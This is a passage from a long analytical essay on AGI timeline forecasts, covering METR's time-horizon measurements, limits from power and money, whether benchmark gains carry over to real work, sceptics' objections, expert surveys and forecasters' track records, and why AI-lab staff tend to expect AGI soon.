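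Epoch AI's estimates allow for more growth. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It considered the likely supply of power, chips and data, and the time signals take to travel between chips, and found that electric power was the tightest limit. Such a run might need hundreds of billions of dollars of hardware, so whether anybody would pay for it is a separate question. Epoch AI has also found that the cost of the largest training runs multiplied by about 2.4 each year from 2016, a rate that would multiply it by about 80 over five more years.

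No company can keep that up for long. 80,000 Hours (2025), an organisation that gives career advice and argues that AGI could come by 2030, expects the bottlenecks to appear by about that year and thinks progress could slow seriously if AGI hasn't arrived by then. For now, spending is still rising. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* proposed checking at the end of 2026 whether Nvidia's data-centre revenue and the big technology companies' spending on AI had both doubled in a year. Fortune reported in August that Nvidia's total quarterly revenue had doubled to $96 billion. Tom's Hardware put the four largest companies' planned capital spending for 2026 at 77% above the year before, which is a little short of doubling but doesn't look like a slowdown.

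METR also looked for limits inside Anthropic and saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would seriously hold the company back in the next 12 months, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. But METR's researchers changed their minds about the possible obstacles several times during the visit and said they weren't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

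So money and electrical power probably won't seriously limit growth until about 2030. The horizon reaches a working year well before then at the current rate, but only around then at the old rate. If progress returns to the old rate, a small further delay could become a long one, because those limits would already be starting to slow growth.

### Whether test scores carry over to real work

When it launched the measure, METR cautioned in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, that the best agents of the time couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

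Part of the reason is the kind of task METR uses. Each task needs a clear goal because a computer has to mark the answer. The agent works without colleagues or competitors, it seldom has to economize on a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins everything. Witkin takes this list from METR's own paper and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may not be clear what needs doing, and people can disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well.

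Until the autumn of 2026 this was mostly an argument from principle, because nobody outside the companies had data on real tasks. Then OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents succeed at jobs of different lengths inside the companies. Naam estimates from these figures that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his.

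Forecasters expected some of this gap. METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam acknowledges that METR thought a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If specialists are ten times faster, a gap of three or four times remains unexplained. Even a gap of 33 times would close in only five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, provided that performance on real tasks grows as fast as performance on tests.

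Naam says it doesn't. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI's November update gives success rates for two lengths of task, enough for a rough check. The bottom two rows below come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each month's two success rates, assuming the tasks are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
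|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks, but by this estimate they still failed at short ones nearly as often. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the data, though the October figure matches the one Naam reached with a more careful method. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

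METR's tests have shown hints of the same split. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for time horizon at 50% success, but its horizon at 80% success was about the same as that of older models. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6, whose 50% result caused excitement, was on the old trend line at 80%.

Whether the 50% or the 80% horizon matters more depends on the work. If a person or a program can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, as in much programming, an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful because someone can throw away the failures. It is less useful for long chains of work in which each step relies on the one before and nobody checks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, considers reliability the central weakness of generative AI, and thinks a graph with a success threshold of only 50% doesn't address it at all. For a company that wants its agents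 to run AI research unattended, even an 80% success rate is probably too low.

Success also varies a lot with the kind of work. In OpenAI's November update, agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The lowest figure is for a kind of programming, so good results on coding tests don't guarantee success even at other kinds of coding.

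Part of the gap may come from how companies train their models. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real use. Scores then rise faster than usefulness, and a forecast based on the scores gives dates that are too early.

These results weaken the third premise but don't refute it. Agents' skills on benchmarks do carry over to paid work, and at OpenAI agents now finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers give them. But anyone who takes "a working week" on METR's chart to mean that an agent can work alone from Monday to Friday, as an employee could, greatly overestimates current systems.

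### Whether something is missing

Better scores won't lead to AGI if the systems lack an ability that more training of the same kind can't give them. Critics have proposed several such abilities.

One objection is that AI models don't learn continually. A model doesn't remember yesterday's work unless somebody saves notes for it. In a June 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave this as his main reason for thinking AGI was not right around the corner. He argued that people are useful at work largely because they pick up context, learn from their mistakes and get better over months, and he saw no obvious way to give language models that ability. 80,000 Hours gives an example from medicine, where AI can already make an accurate diagnosis but is a long way from guiding a patient through six months of treatment and adjusting it as the patient responds.

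The usual reply is that workarounds may be good enough. Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 once a program preserved the model's earlier reasoning, which suggests that ordinary engineering can fix a good part of the problem, at least for short games. Such fixes might not work as well for a job that lasts a year.

Another candidate is research judgement, meaning the ability to choose a promising question and notice when an approach is failing. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply here because it needs quick, clear feedback on each attempt, and a research direction may take a year to prove good or bad. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly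 half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers also find their own agents weak at research judgement and at planning experiments.

METR has also tried to measure AI models' originality in dollars. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of work on each further 1% gain, most of it on ideas that fail. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt and looked for the budget at which a person would start to achieve more than the AI for the same money. These budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The contest's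 maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable but that many weren't very original.

These scores are low, but a year earlier they would have been zero. The contest is also an unusually hard starting point, because volunteers had already made dozens of improvements, including the easy ones.

Yann LeCun raises the most radical objection. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and left Meta to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system trained mainly to predict text never learns how the physical world works, and that AI needs to learn much as a baby does, by predicting what will happen in that world.

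LeCun has also used a mathematical argument since 2023. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays correct is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model gets one in a thousand pieces of text wrong, an answer of 1,000 pieces is right 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1% of the time. The formula is correct, but it makes long tasks hopeless only if the model can't recover from a mistake. Agents often do recover, because they run their code, see that it fails and fix it. They now work through tasks that need far more than 5,000 pieces of text, so the argument no longer shows a general limit on long tasks. The argument is stronger for tasks where nothing reveals a mistake, which are also the tasks on which METR found models weakest. LeCun's claim about the physical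 world could be right without delaying AI research much, since most of that research happens on computers.

Claims that AI can't do something have a poor record. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, points out that until about a decade ago, anyone could name simple things that people did easily and AI couldn't, such as recognising an object in a photograph. Since then AI has quickly disproved many prominent claims of this kind, and Karnofsky thinks it no longer has stable, well-understood limitations. For example, *Five Hinge‑Questions*, which argues for longer timelines, claimed that reasoning models "still haven't produced one novel mathematical result". But in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude. Others have since verified the proof, according to Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People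 Are Directionally Correct*.

The record gives sceptics a reason to be careful, but it can't show that every gap will close. Answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence about tasks whose results nobody can check. In this case, a mathematician was also working with the AI.

Some sceptics have changed their views. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts that Patel shortened his timeline in November 2026 after METR's report on Anthropic. The report also surprised people who had never been sceptics. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either. Mother Jones found that some previously sceptical observers had partly changed their minds. LeCun had not changed his as of September, and Naam was still arguing in late November that the famous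 charts are misleading. Marcus conceded in May that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was "a real advance", but he credited the conventional software that developers had built around the model, an approach he has recommended for years.

These people changed their minds mostly because of evidence about how fast AI was progressing on tasks that a computer can mark. None of them seems to have changed their view because a model had begun to show good judgement.

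### Williams's argument from prior probability

The philosopher Dan Williams offers a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on any one premise. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", the view that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that those systems will transform the world very soon after. Together, these claims imply the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years. Changes like that almost never happen, so a sensible person should think this one very unlikely before looking at any evidence.

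How much this matters depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that somebody starts with a 1% chance that such a transformation will begin within five years, and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the transformation is coming as if it isn't. The probability rises to about 17%, which is too high to ignore but still means the transformation is unlikely. Somebody who started at 10% would end up at about 69%. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and still disagree about the conclusion.

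It is hard to choose where to start. The claim that the biggest change in history will happen by 2030 sounds wild, but believers think it follows from the ordinary-sounding claim that a trend that has lasted seven years will last two more. Williams also concedes that the forecasting record favours the believers. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Those forecasters had presumably also reasoned from how rarely such leaps occur.

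Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". It accepts that progress is rapid and doesn't assume that human minds have some mysterious quality that machines could never copy. Williams thinks that even the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that believers are wrong about speed and scale. Self-improvement might be slower, superintelligence weaker and more uneven, and the transformation more gradual, but things would still be moving in the direction the believers describe. He knows of no decisive sceptical argument, so he thinks society has to take seriously the chance that the believers are right.

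His argument from prior probability is therefore weak against the claim that AGI will arrive eventually. It is stronger against the claim that AGI will arrive within five years, and strongest against the third claim, that the world will change almost at once.

### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also focus on the third claim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how people and organisations work. Companies can improve models in months, but the last stage usually takes decades.

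Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned the factory floor around many small motors, retrained workers and reorganised production. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

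In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania says that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to save or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. In 2025, 80,000 Hours listed calm markets among the reasons to expect AGI later. In May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* said of Mythos that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to hand work over to AI.

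Believers reply that a sufficiently general AI would spread faster than electric motors did. Factories had to be rebuilt around the motor, but a company could brief an AI worker much as it briefs a new employee, using equipment it already owns. This reply assumes that the AI can learn the job, which is the issue in the dispute about continual learning.

Their better reply is that AI companies don't need to wait for anyone else. Their staff are enthusiastic, no regulator has to approve each use, and they make the tools themselves. By October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Electricity took decades to be adopted on that scale. If AI research is the first job that AI takes over, superintelligence could arrive while most hospitals are still testing their first AI tools.

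Slow diffusion makes it much less likely that the economy will be unrecognisable a year or two after AGI, but it is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. An investor who expects normal economic growth in 2029 and an AI researcher who expects AI to be better than people at AI research by then could both be right.

### Where the disagreement lies

The argument needs all four premises to be true, so moderate doubt about each one leaves substantial doubt about the whole. A person who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only 41%. Lowering any one premise to 40% reduces that to 20%. This calculation is crude, because if a premise is false, AGI might arrive only a few years later rather than decades later.

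Most of the disagreement is about the third and fourth premises. Naam, who calls the charts wrong, concedes that they may be "narrowly correct" about the benchmark. The second premise matters a great deal for forecasts of the 2030s, but few people on either side expect a shortage of money or electricity to stop progress before 2028.

The third and fourth premises largely depend on whether AI that keeps improving at work a computer can mark will also become good at work that nobody can mark quickly. Believers expect it to, because skills have carried over before and a small improvement each time is enough. Sceptics point to agents that can work through long programming tasks but still struggle to plan experiments. Two of the measurements above would show fairly early who is right. One is the length of real tasks that agents inside the companies complete 80% of the time, which has stayed at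 around 15 minutes. The other is the number of AI-designed evaluations that METR's researchers would want to use, which was zero in November.

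## Who holds short timelines, and why those people

Whether people expect AI's skill at tests to carry over to messier tasks depends a lot on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most of those at the frontier labs saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving what they already had. The academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to remove. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

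Sceptics suspect that lab staff believe what their investors would like to be true, while lab staff suspect that academics haven't kept up. Both suspicions are easier to judge after seeing how far apart the groups are and whose forecasts have come true.

### What each group forecasts

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, before GPT-5 and most of the agents people now argue about. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who published in six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses.

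For the AI Futures Project, the table uses the "automated coder", the milestone its authors update most often. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid 2030 in April. The August figure comes from the project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), in which the authors moved their forecasts slightly earlier. The Metaculus dates are from the site's list of AGI questions as of 26 July 2026.

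| Group | When they answered | Sample | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 2025 | Amodei | Very powerful AI | Within two to three years |
| Company leaders | 2026 | Brockman | Almost any intellectual task people do on a computer | Within a couple of years |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated coder | Medians of mid 2028 and mid 2030 |
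| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 forecasters | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 forecasters | General AI, including the robot | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 researchers in all | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2042 |
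| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | The same | Median of 2050, on the same condition |

The company leaders' and the expert panel's forecasts are at opposite ends of the range, partly because they are forecasting different milestones. The AI Futures dates are also conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. AI Futures only settled on that condition in August. Until then, its documents implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, although some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

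The AI Impacts expert survey gave a date eight years earlier than the institute's, which is surprising because it asked about every task, including physical ones that should take longer than the office work the institute asked about. It was also conducted more than a year earlier. Its respondents had all published machine-learning papers, whereas the institute's panel also includes economists and policy researchers, so closeness to the technology may explain part of the gap. Wording may explain more, since AI Impacts got 2098 when it asked about occupations instead of tasks. Portfolio adds that AI Impacts probably reached too few people at the frontier labs, which now publish less in the venues it drew on. A fuller sample would probably have given an earlier date.

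Superforecasters have a reputation for caution, and they are sometimes more cautious than AI experts. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that six years of AI progress, as much as there had been from 2018 to 2024, would soon happen in two. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They still thought the speedup unlikely even assuming such AI, so most of their doubt was about what the AI would lead to.

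In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, though, the superforecasters expected AGI three years sooner than the experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

Sceptics often cite an older survey, conducted for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). 76% of the researchers surveyed thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. The question was about methods, not dates, so someone who expected a breakthrough the following year could have agreed with the majority.

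A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers do think like this. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. But 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. These shares total 118%, so at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it already existed or would arrive within five years. Such a small online sample can't establish that opinion has shifted since 2025.

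### How earlier forecasts turned out

Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and it won one. A single miss could be bad luck, but forecasters underestimated AI progress again in 2026, on a much easier question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would complete at 80% success on METR's benchmark by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 for the superforecasters. Less than three weeks later, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was most of the growth the panel had expected over eight months.

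Kokotajlo has the best-known record on the other side. In 2021, when almost nobody outside the field had talked to a language model, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. Astral Codex Ten lists three mistakes in it, two of which were dates that were too late. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

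Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also worked on *AI 2027*, so he had an interest in Kokotajlo's reputation. Williams, a sceptic, agrees that the 2021 story held up surprisingly well. Still, a forecaster singled out after a success may just have been lucky. If 100 people each publish a story about the future and each has a 2% chance of looking right, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, and readers will remember that one.

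*AI 2027* is a fairer test, because people were already watching Kokotajlo when he published it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario and found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, each year of the scenario takes sixteen months, and an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Some predicted events hadn't happened. As far as the project could tell, China's government hadn't merged the country's AI projects. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't secure against their own agents, so the project didn't credit them with the security level of the scenario's fictional company. The biggest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't grown at all on the survey the project used, though it now doubts that the survey was a good measure.

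The authors graded their own forecasts and chose what to include. Naam gives them a lower grade because the original scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that agents can handle. Both grades can be right, since the authors average over many quantities and Naam looks at only one. That quantity matters a great deal, however, because it comes closest to the work that AI would have to take over. Naam also says these forecasters have been "stunningly accurate" in many cases.

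Amodei made a prediction that is easier to check. In March 2025, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Around the end of 2025, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Claude had written every line of code he had added in thirty days, about 40,000 lines (thezvi, 2026, *AI #149*). But Cherny was using his own product at the company that makes it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that AI wrote over 80% of all the code the company merged in May 2026. That was well short of "essentially all" two months after the second deadline, even though Anthropic uses AI more than almost any other company. Amodei's prediction was too early, but people who dismissed it in March 2025 were probably further off.

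Some warnings about AI have also been wrong about timing. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) says the main risks predicted in the loud safety debates of 2023 and 2024 over releasing models openly did not arrive on time.

These are only a few cases, but the errors follow a pattern. Forecasters who expect slow progress have underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Those who expect fast progress have predicted AI's abilities well but have been less accurate about how people would respond, including propagandists, governments, the public and programmers at other companies. This is a reason to be more cautious about short timelines for milestones that depend more on other people adopting AI.

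### Rob Wiblin changes his mind

Around the start of 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode on why many experts expected AGI later than they had a year earlier. He described how forecasts had shortened after OpenAI's first reasoning models and then lengthened again. Wiblin still took AGI seriously. One section of the episode is about why the "radical pessimists" were still wrong, and the last is called "Even long timelines are short".

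In a follow-up, Wiblin (2026) admits that opinion had turned by the time he published his original piece. His example is the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, gives a listener's account of what persuaded him. Wiblin thought the turning point was Claude Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers tried in December and found they could trust. He also cited the faster doubling of METR's time horizons and the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue. That growth has to slow down, because otherwise the company's revenue would equal the output of the whole world in early 2028, and this is a good reason not to extend any of these curves too far.

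80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an episode Wiblin recorded on 3 July, lists seven big pieces of evidence from the year. Wiblin found the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looked. His main doubt was about messy work. He described some odd attempts to measure it, including simulated vending machines, a group of AI agents that organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap between clean and messy tasks among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

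So he changed his forecast without dropping his main reason for doubt. That seems right, since better programming agents are evidence about programming. The timing is less reassuring, because he moved when other forecasters did. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, and during 2025 only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. From January to April 2026, every forecaster who changed their date moved it earlier.

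A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance might think next year's evidence is equally likely to raise that to 50% or lower it to 10%, which still averages 30%. If they expect it to go up, they should raise it now. By this standard, going back and forth as Wiblin did is less worrying than drifting in one direction. AI Impacts' respondents put the arrival of human-level machines at 2061 when asked in 2016, at 2047 in 2023 and at 2042 in 2024. Different people answered each time, but as a group they look slow to react to new evidence.

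### Explanations for short timelines

The first explanation critics give is money. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that frontier labs have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors, while academics answer to reviewers. A start-up founder said that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Money can also influence staff who own shares without making them lie, because they may examine the arguments for a big future less carefully than the arguments against it.

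This explains optimistic announcements better than it explains fear. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt", he added. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also reports his claim that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express more fear in private. He is only one witness and he has a cause, but he was giving up a job at the company he accused.

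Another explanation is that the labs hire people who already expect AGI soon. Lab researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. This sorting can produce a large gap between the labs and everyone else, even if nobody learns anything new or changes their mind. For example, if 100 of 1,000 new graduates expect AGI within five years, and 45% of them join a lab but only 5% of the others do, the labs get 45 people from each group. Half of the labs' recruits then have short timelines, compared with 55 of the 910 graduates who stay outside, or 6%.

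Sorting also affects who answers surveys and attends events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the speakers began at a Harvard event, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The questions differed slightly and capabilities had advanced in between, but much of the gap probably reflects who chose to come. The study by Field and colleagues has the same problem, because only 25 of the 182 researchers they invited agreed to talk, and ten of those came through personal networks and recommendations.

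Lab staff give a more flattering explanation, that they know more. Some of this knowledge is secret. Zvi points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up, but that the scores of its unreleased models rule this out. Lab staff also draw on experience. One researcher described remembering what AI was like two and four years ago, and all the arguments people made at the time that it would stall, which "just turned out to be false".

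Better information can't fully explain short timelines, because well-informed people still disagree. Lambert, who trains language models, listened to Dwarkesh Patel interview three researchers, John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, about current methods. He agreed with most of their technical claims for the first hour, but was then surprised by their timelines. According to a summary he had GPT-6 Astra make, Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive in about two years, while O'Neill expected this to take five to ten years.

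Conformity could make a few people's judgement look like a consensus. Lambert thinks that the competitive AI scene in San Francisco "amplifies any AI concern", and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already anxious before thousands of agents started working alongside them. Most of the people Field et al. interviewed said their colleagues shared their views. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Lambert quotes, complained of "bandwagoning towards 'singularity soon'" in the AI safety community.

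Forecasters borrow from each other, and the AI Futures Project's August update is unusually open about it. One input is how quickly AI's help to programmers is growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain doubled about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought it was slower. In this case, deferring to friends made his timeline longer. He was also struck that three methods of forecasting an automated coder gave him nearly the same date. But he had guessed the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker support than it sounds, and the update says its authors may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

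Borrowing is sensible for each forecaster and misleading for anyone who counts heads. If *n* forecasts are equally uncertain and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are worth about two. Adding another thousand would hardly help.

The last explanation compares short timelines to a religious expectation of the end of the world. Lambert says the step from lab staff's anxiety about their agents to human extinction "feels very religious". His remark is about risk, but critics apply the same comparison to dates, describing a small community that expects a great event soon and sometimes moves the date.

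The comparison would fit this community better if it only explained away its failed predictions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish probabilities, list their mistakes, and have moved their median forecasts both earlier and later.

Ngo expects people with short timelines to be "directionally correct" compared with almost everyone outside their community, "but factually wrong". He thinks there will be no superintelligence in the next eight years, even without a long pause, but that things will move so fast that it will feel as if those people had been right. Lambert largely agrees. People should be able to tell by late 2034 whether the forecast was a good one.

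### Explanations for long timelines

Most of these explanations apply equally well to people who doubt short timelines. Academics have reputations to protect, and one PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought that academics who discussed such things feared losing their funding. Peer review rewards people who find faults, and a professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". AI researchers have good reason to be cautious, because their field has overpromised for decades, but the same caution will also make them slow to accept a promise that is true.

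Lack of experience with current tools probably matters just as much. Karpathy, one of the best-known programmers in AI, reversed his view of agents within two months when better ones came out. A professor who last tried an agent in the spring of 2025 would reasonably still hold the view Karpathy held that October. One lab researcher found it "ironic" that academics seemed less aware of what was happening than many politicians.

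Sceptics can have money at stake too. LeCun's company stands to gain if he is right about large language models. Sceptics also conform to the people around them. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies just want to make money from applications. Others described similar doubts in Germany and Britain. The truth about AI presumably doesn't vary by country, so these differences suggest that people's surroundings influence their views, though Europeans may see the evidence more clearly from a distance.

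### Why an explanation isn't a refutation

Suppose someone showed that Amodei would have predicted powerful AI within three years no matter what he had seen, because his company needs investors. His prediction would then not be evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, but that wouldn't mean powerful AI is further away.

A statement should move a listener only to the extent that the speaker is more likely to make it when it's true than when it's false. If a listener gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance, and an executive would say AGI is coming "soon" 90% of the time whether or not it is, the listener should stay at 30%. If the executive would say it 90% of the time when AGI is close and 60% of the time when it isn't, the listener should go up to 39%. A strong bias makes the statement nearly useless as evidence, but it doesn't justify going below 30%, which would take evidence about AI itself.

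Even if we discount executives' claims because they own shares and professors' claims because they have reputations to protect, we still have the measurements and the arguments about whether skills shown on tests carry over to real work. People on both sides tend to forget this once they have heard a persuasive explanation of their opponents' motives. Such explanations are still useful for deciding how much to trust someone when the measurements are secret. It then matters a lot whether lab staff have short timelines because they have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, or because people with short timelines apply for jobs at labs.

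### Telling selection from information

These explanations make different predictions, which somebody could check by asking people for their timelines when they join a lab and again later.

| Why lab staff have short timelines | On their first day | After a year | Outsiders who get access but keep their own jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labs attract believers | Already short | Little change | Little change |
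| They have private information | Ordinary | Shorter | Shorter |
| They conform to colleagues | Ordinary | Shorter | Little change |

The last column is the most useful because it distinguishes the effect of information from the effect of conformity. The Harvard researchers asked their audience the same questions before and after an event, and the same method would work here. No lab has published such a survey of its staff.

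The four former lab researchers whose views Field and colleagues could classify were divided over the path to automated AI research, whereas current staff mostly saw a clear one. The former staff had seen the inside of a lab and no longer worked among believers, so their doubts are weak, indirect evidence that conformity helps explain current staff's views. But people who doubt may also be more likely to leave, the former staff's information was out of date, and four is a very small sample.

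METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 comes much closer to the test in the last column. Its researchers got deep access without joining the company, and found more acceleration than they had expected. They work in Berkeley on the risks of advanced AI, so they aren't typical outsiders. But if they had simply picked up the views of people around them, they should have expected the acceleration. Zvi was surprised that anyone was surprised, because people with inside information had been saying for months that it pointed to short timelines. The episode suggests that at least some of what lab staff believe comes from information outsiders can't see.

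The labs could easily test whether their staff know more than outsiders by having both groups write sealed forecasts of how models will score on public tests over the next year. If staff really know more, their forecasts should be more accurate, especially for models that already exist but haven't been released. If they mostly share a general optimism about AI, their forecasts should be too high.

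## How the belief shapes the reading of AI companies' claims

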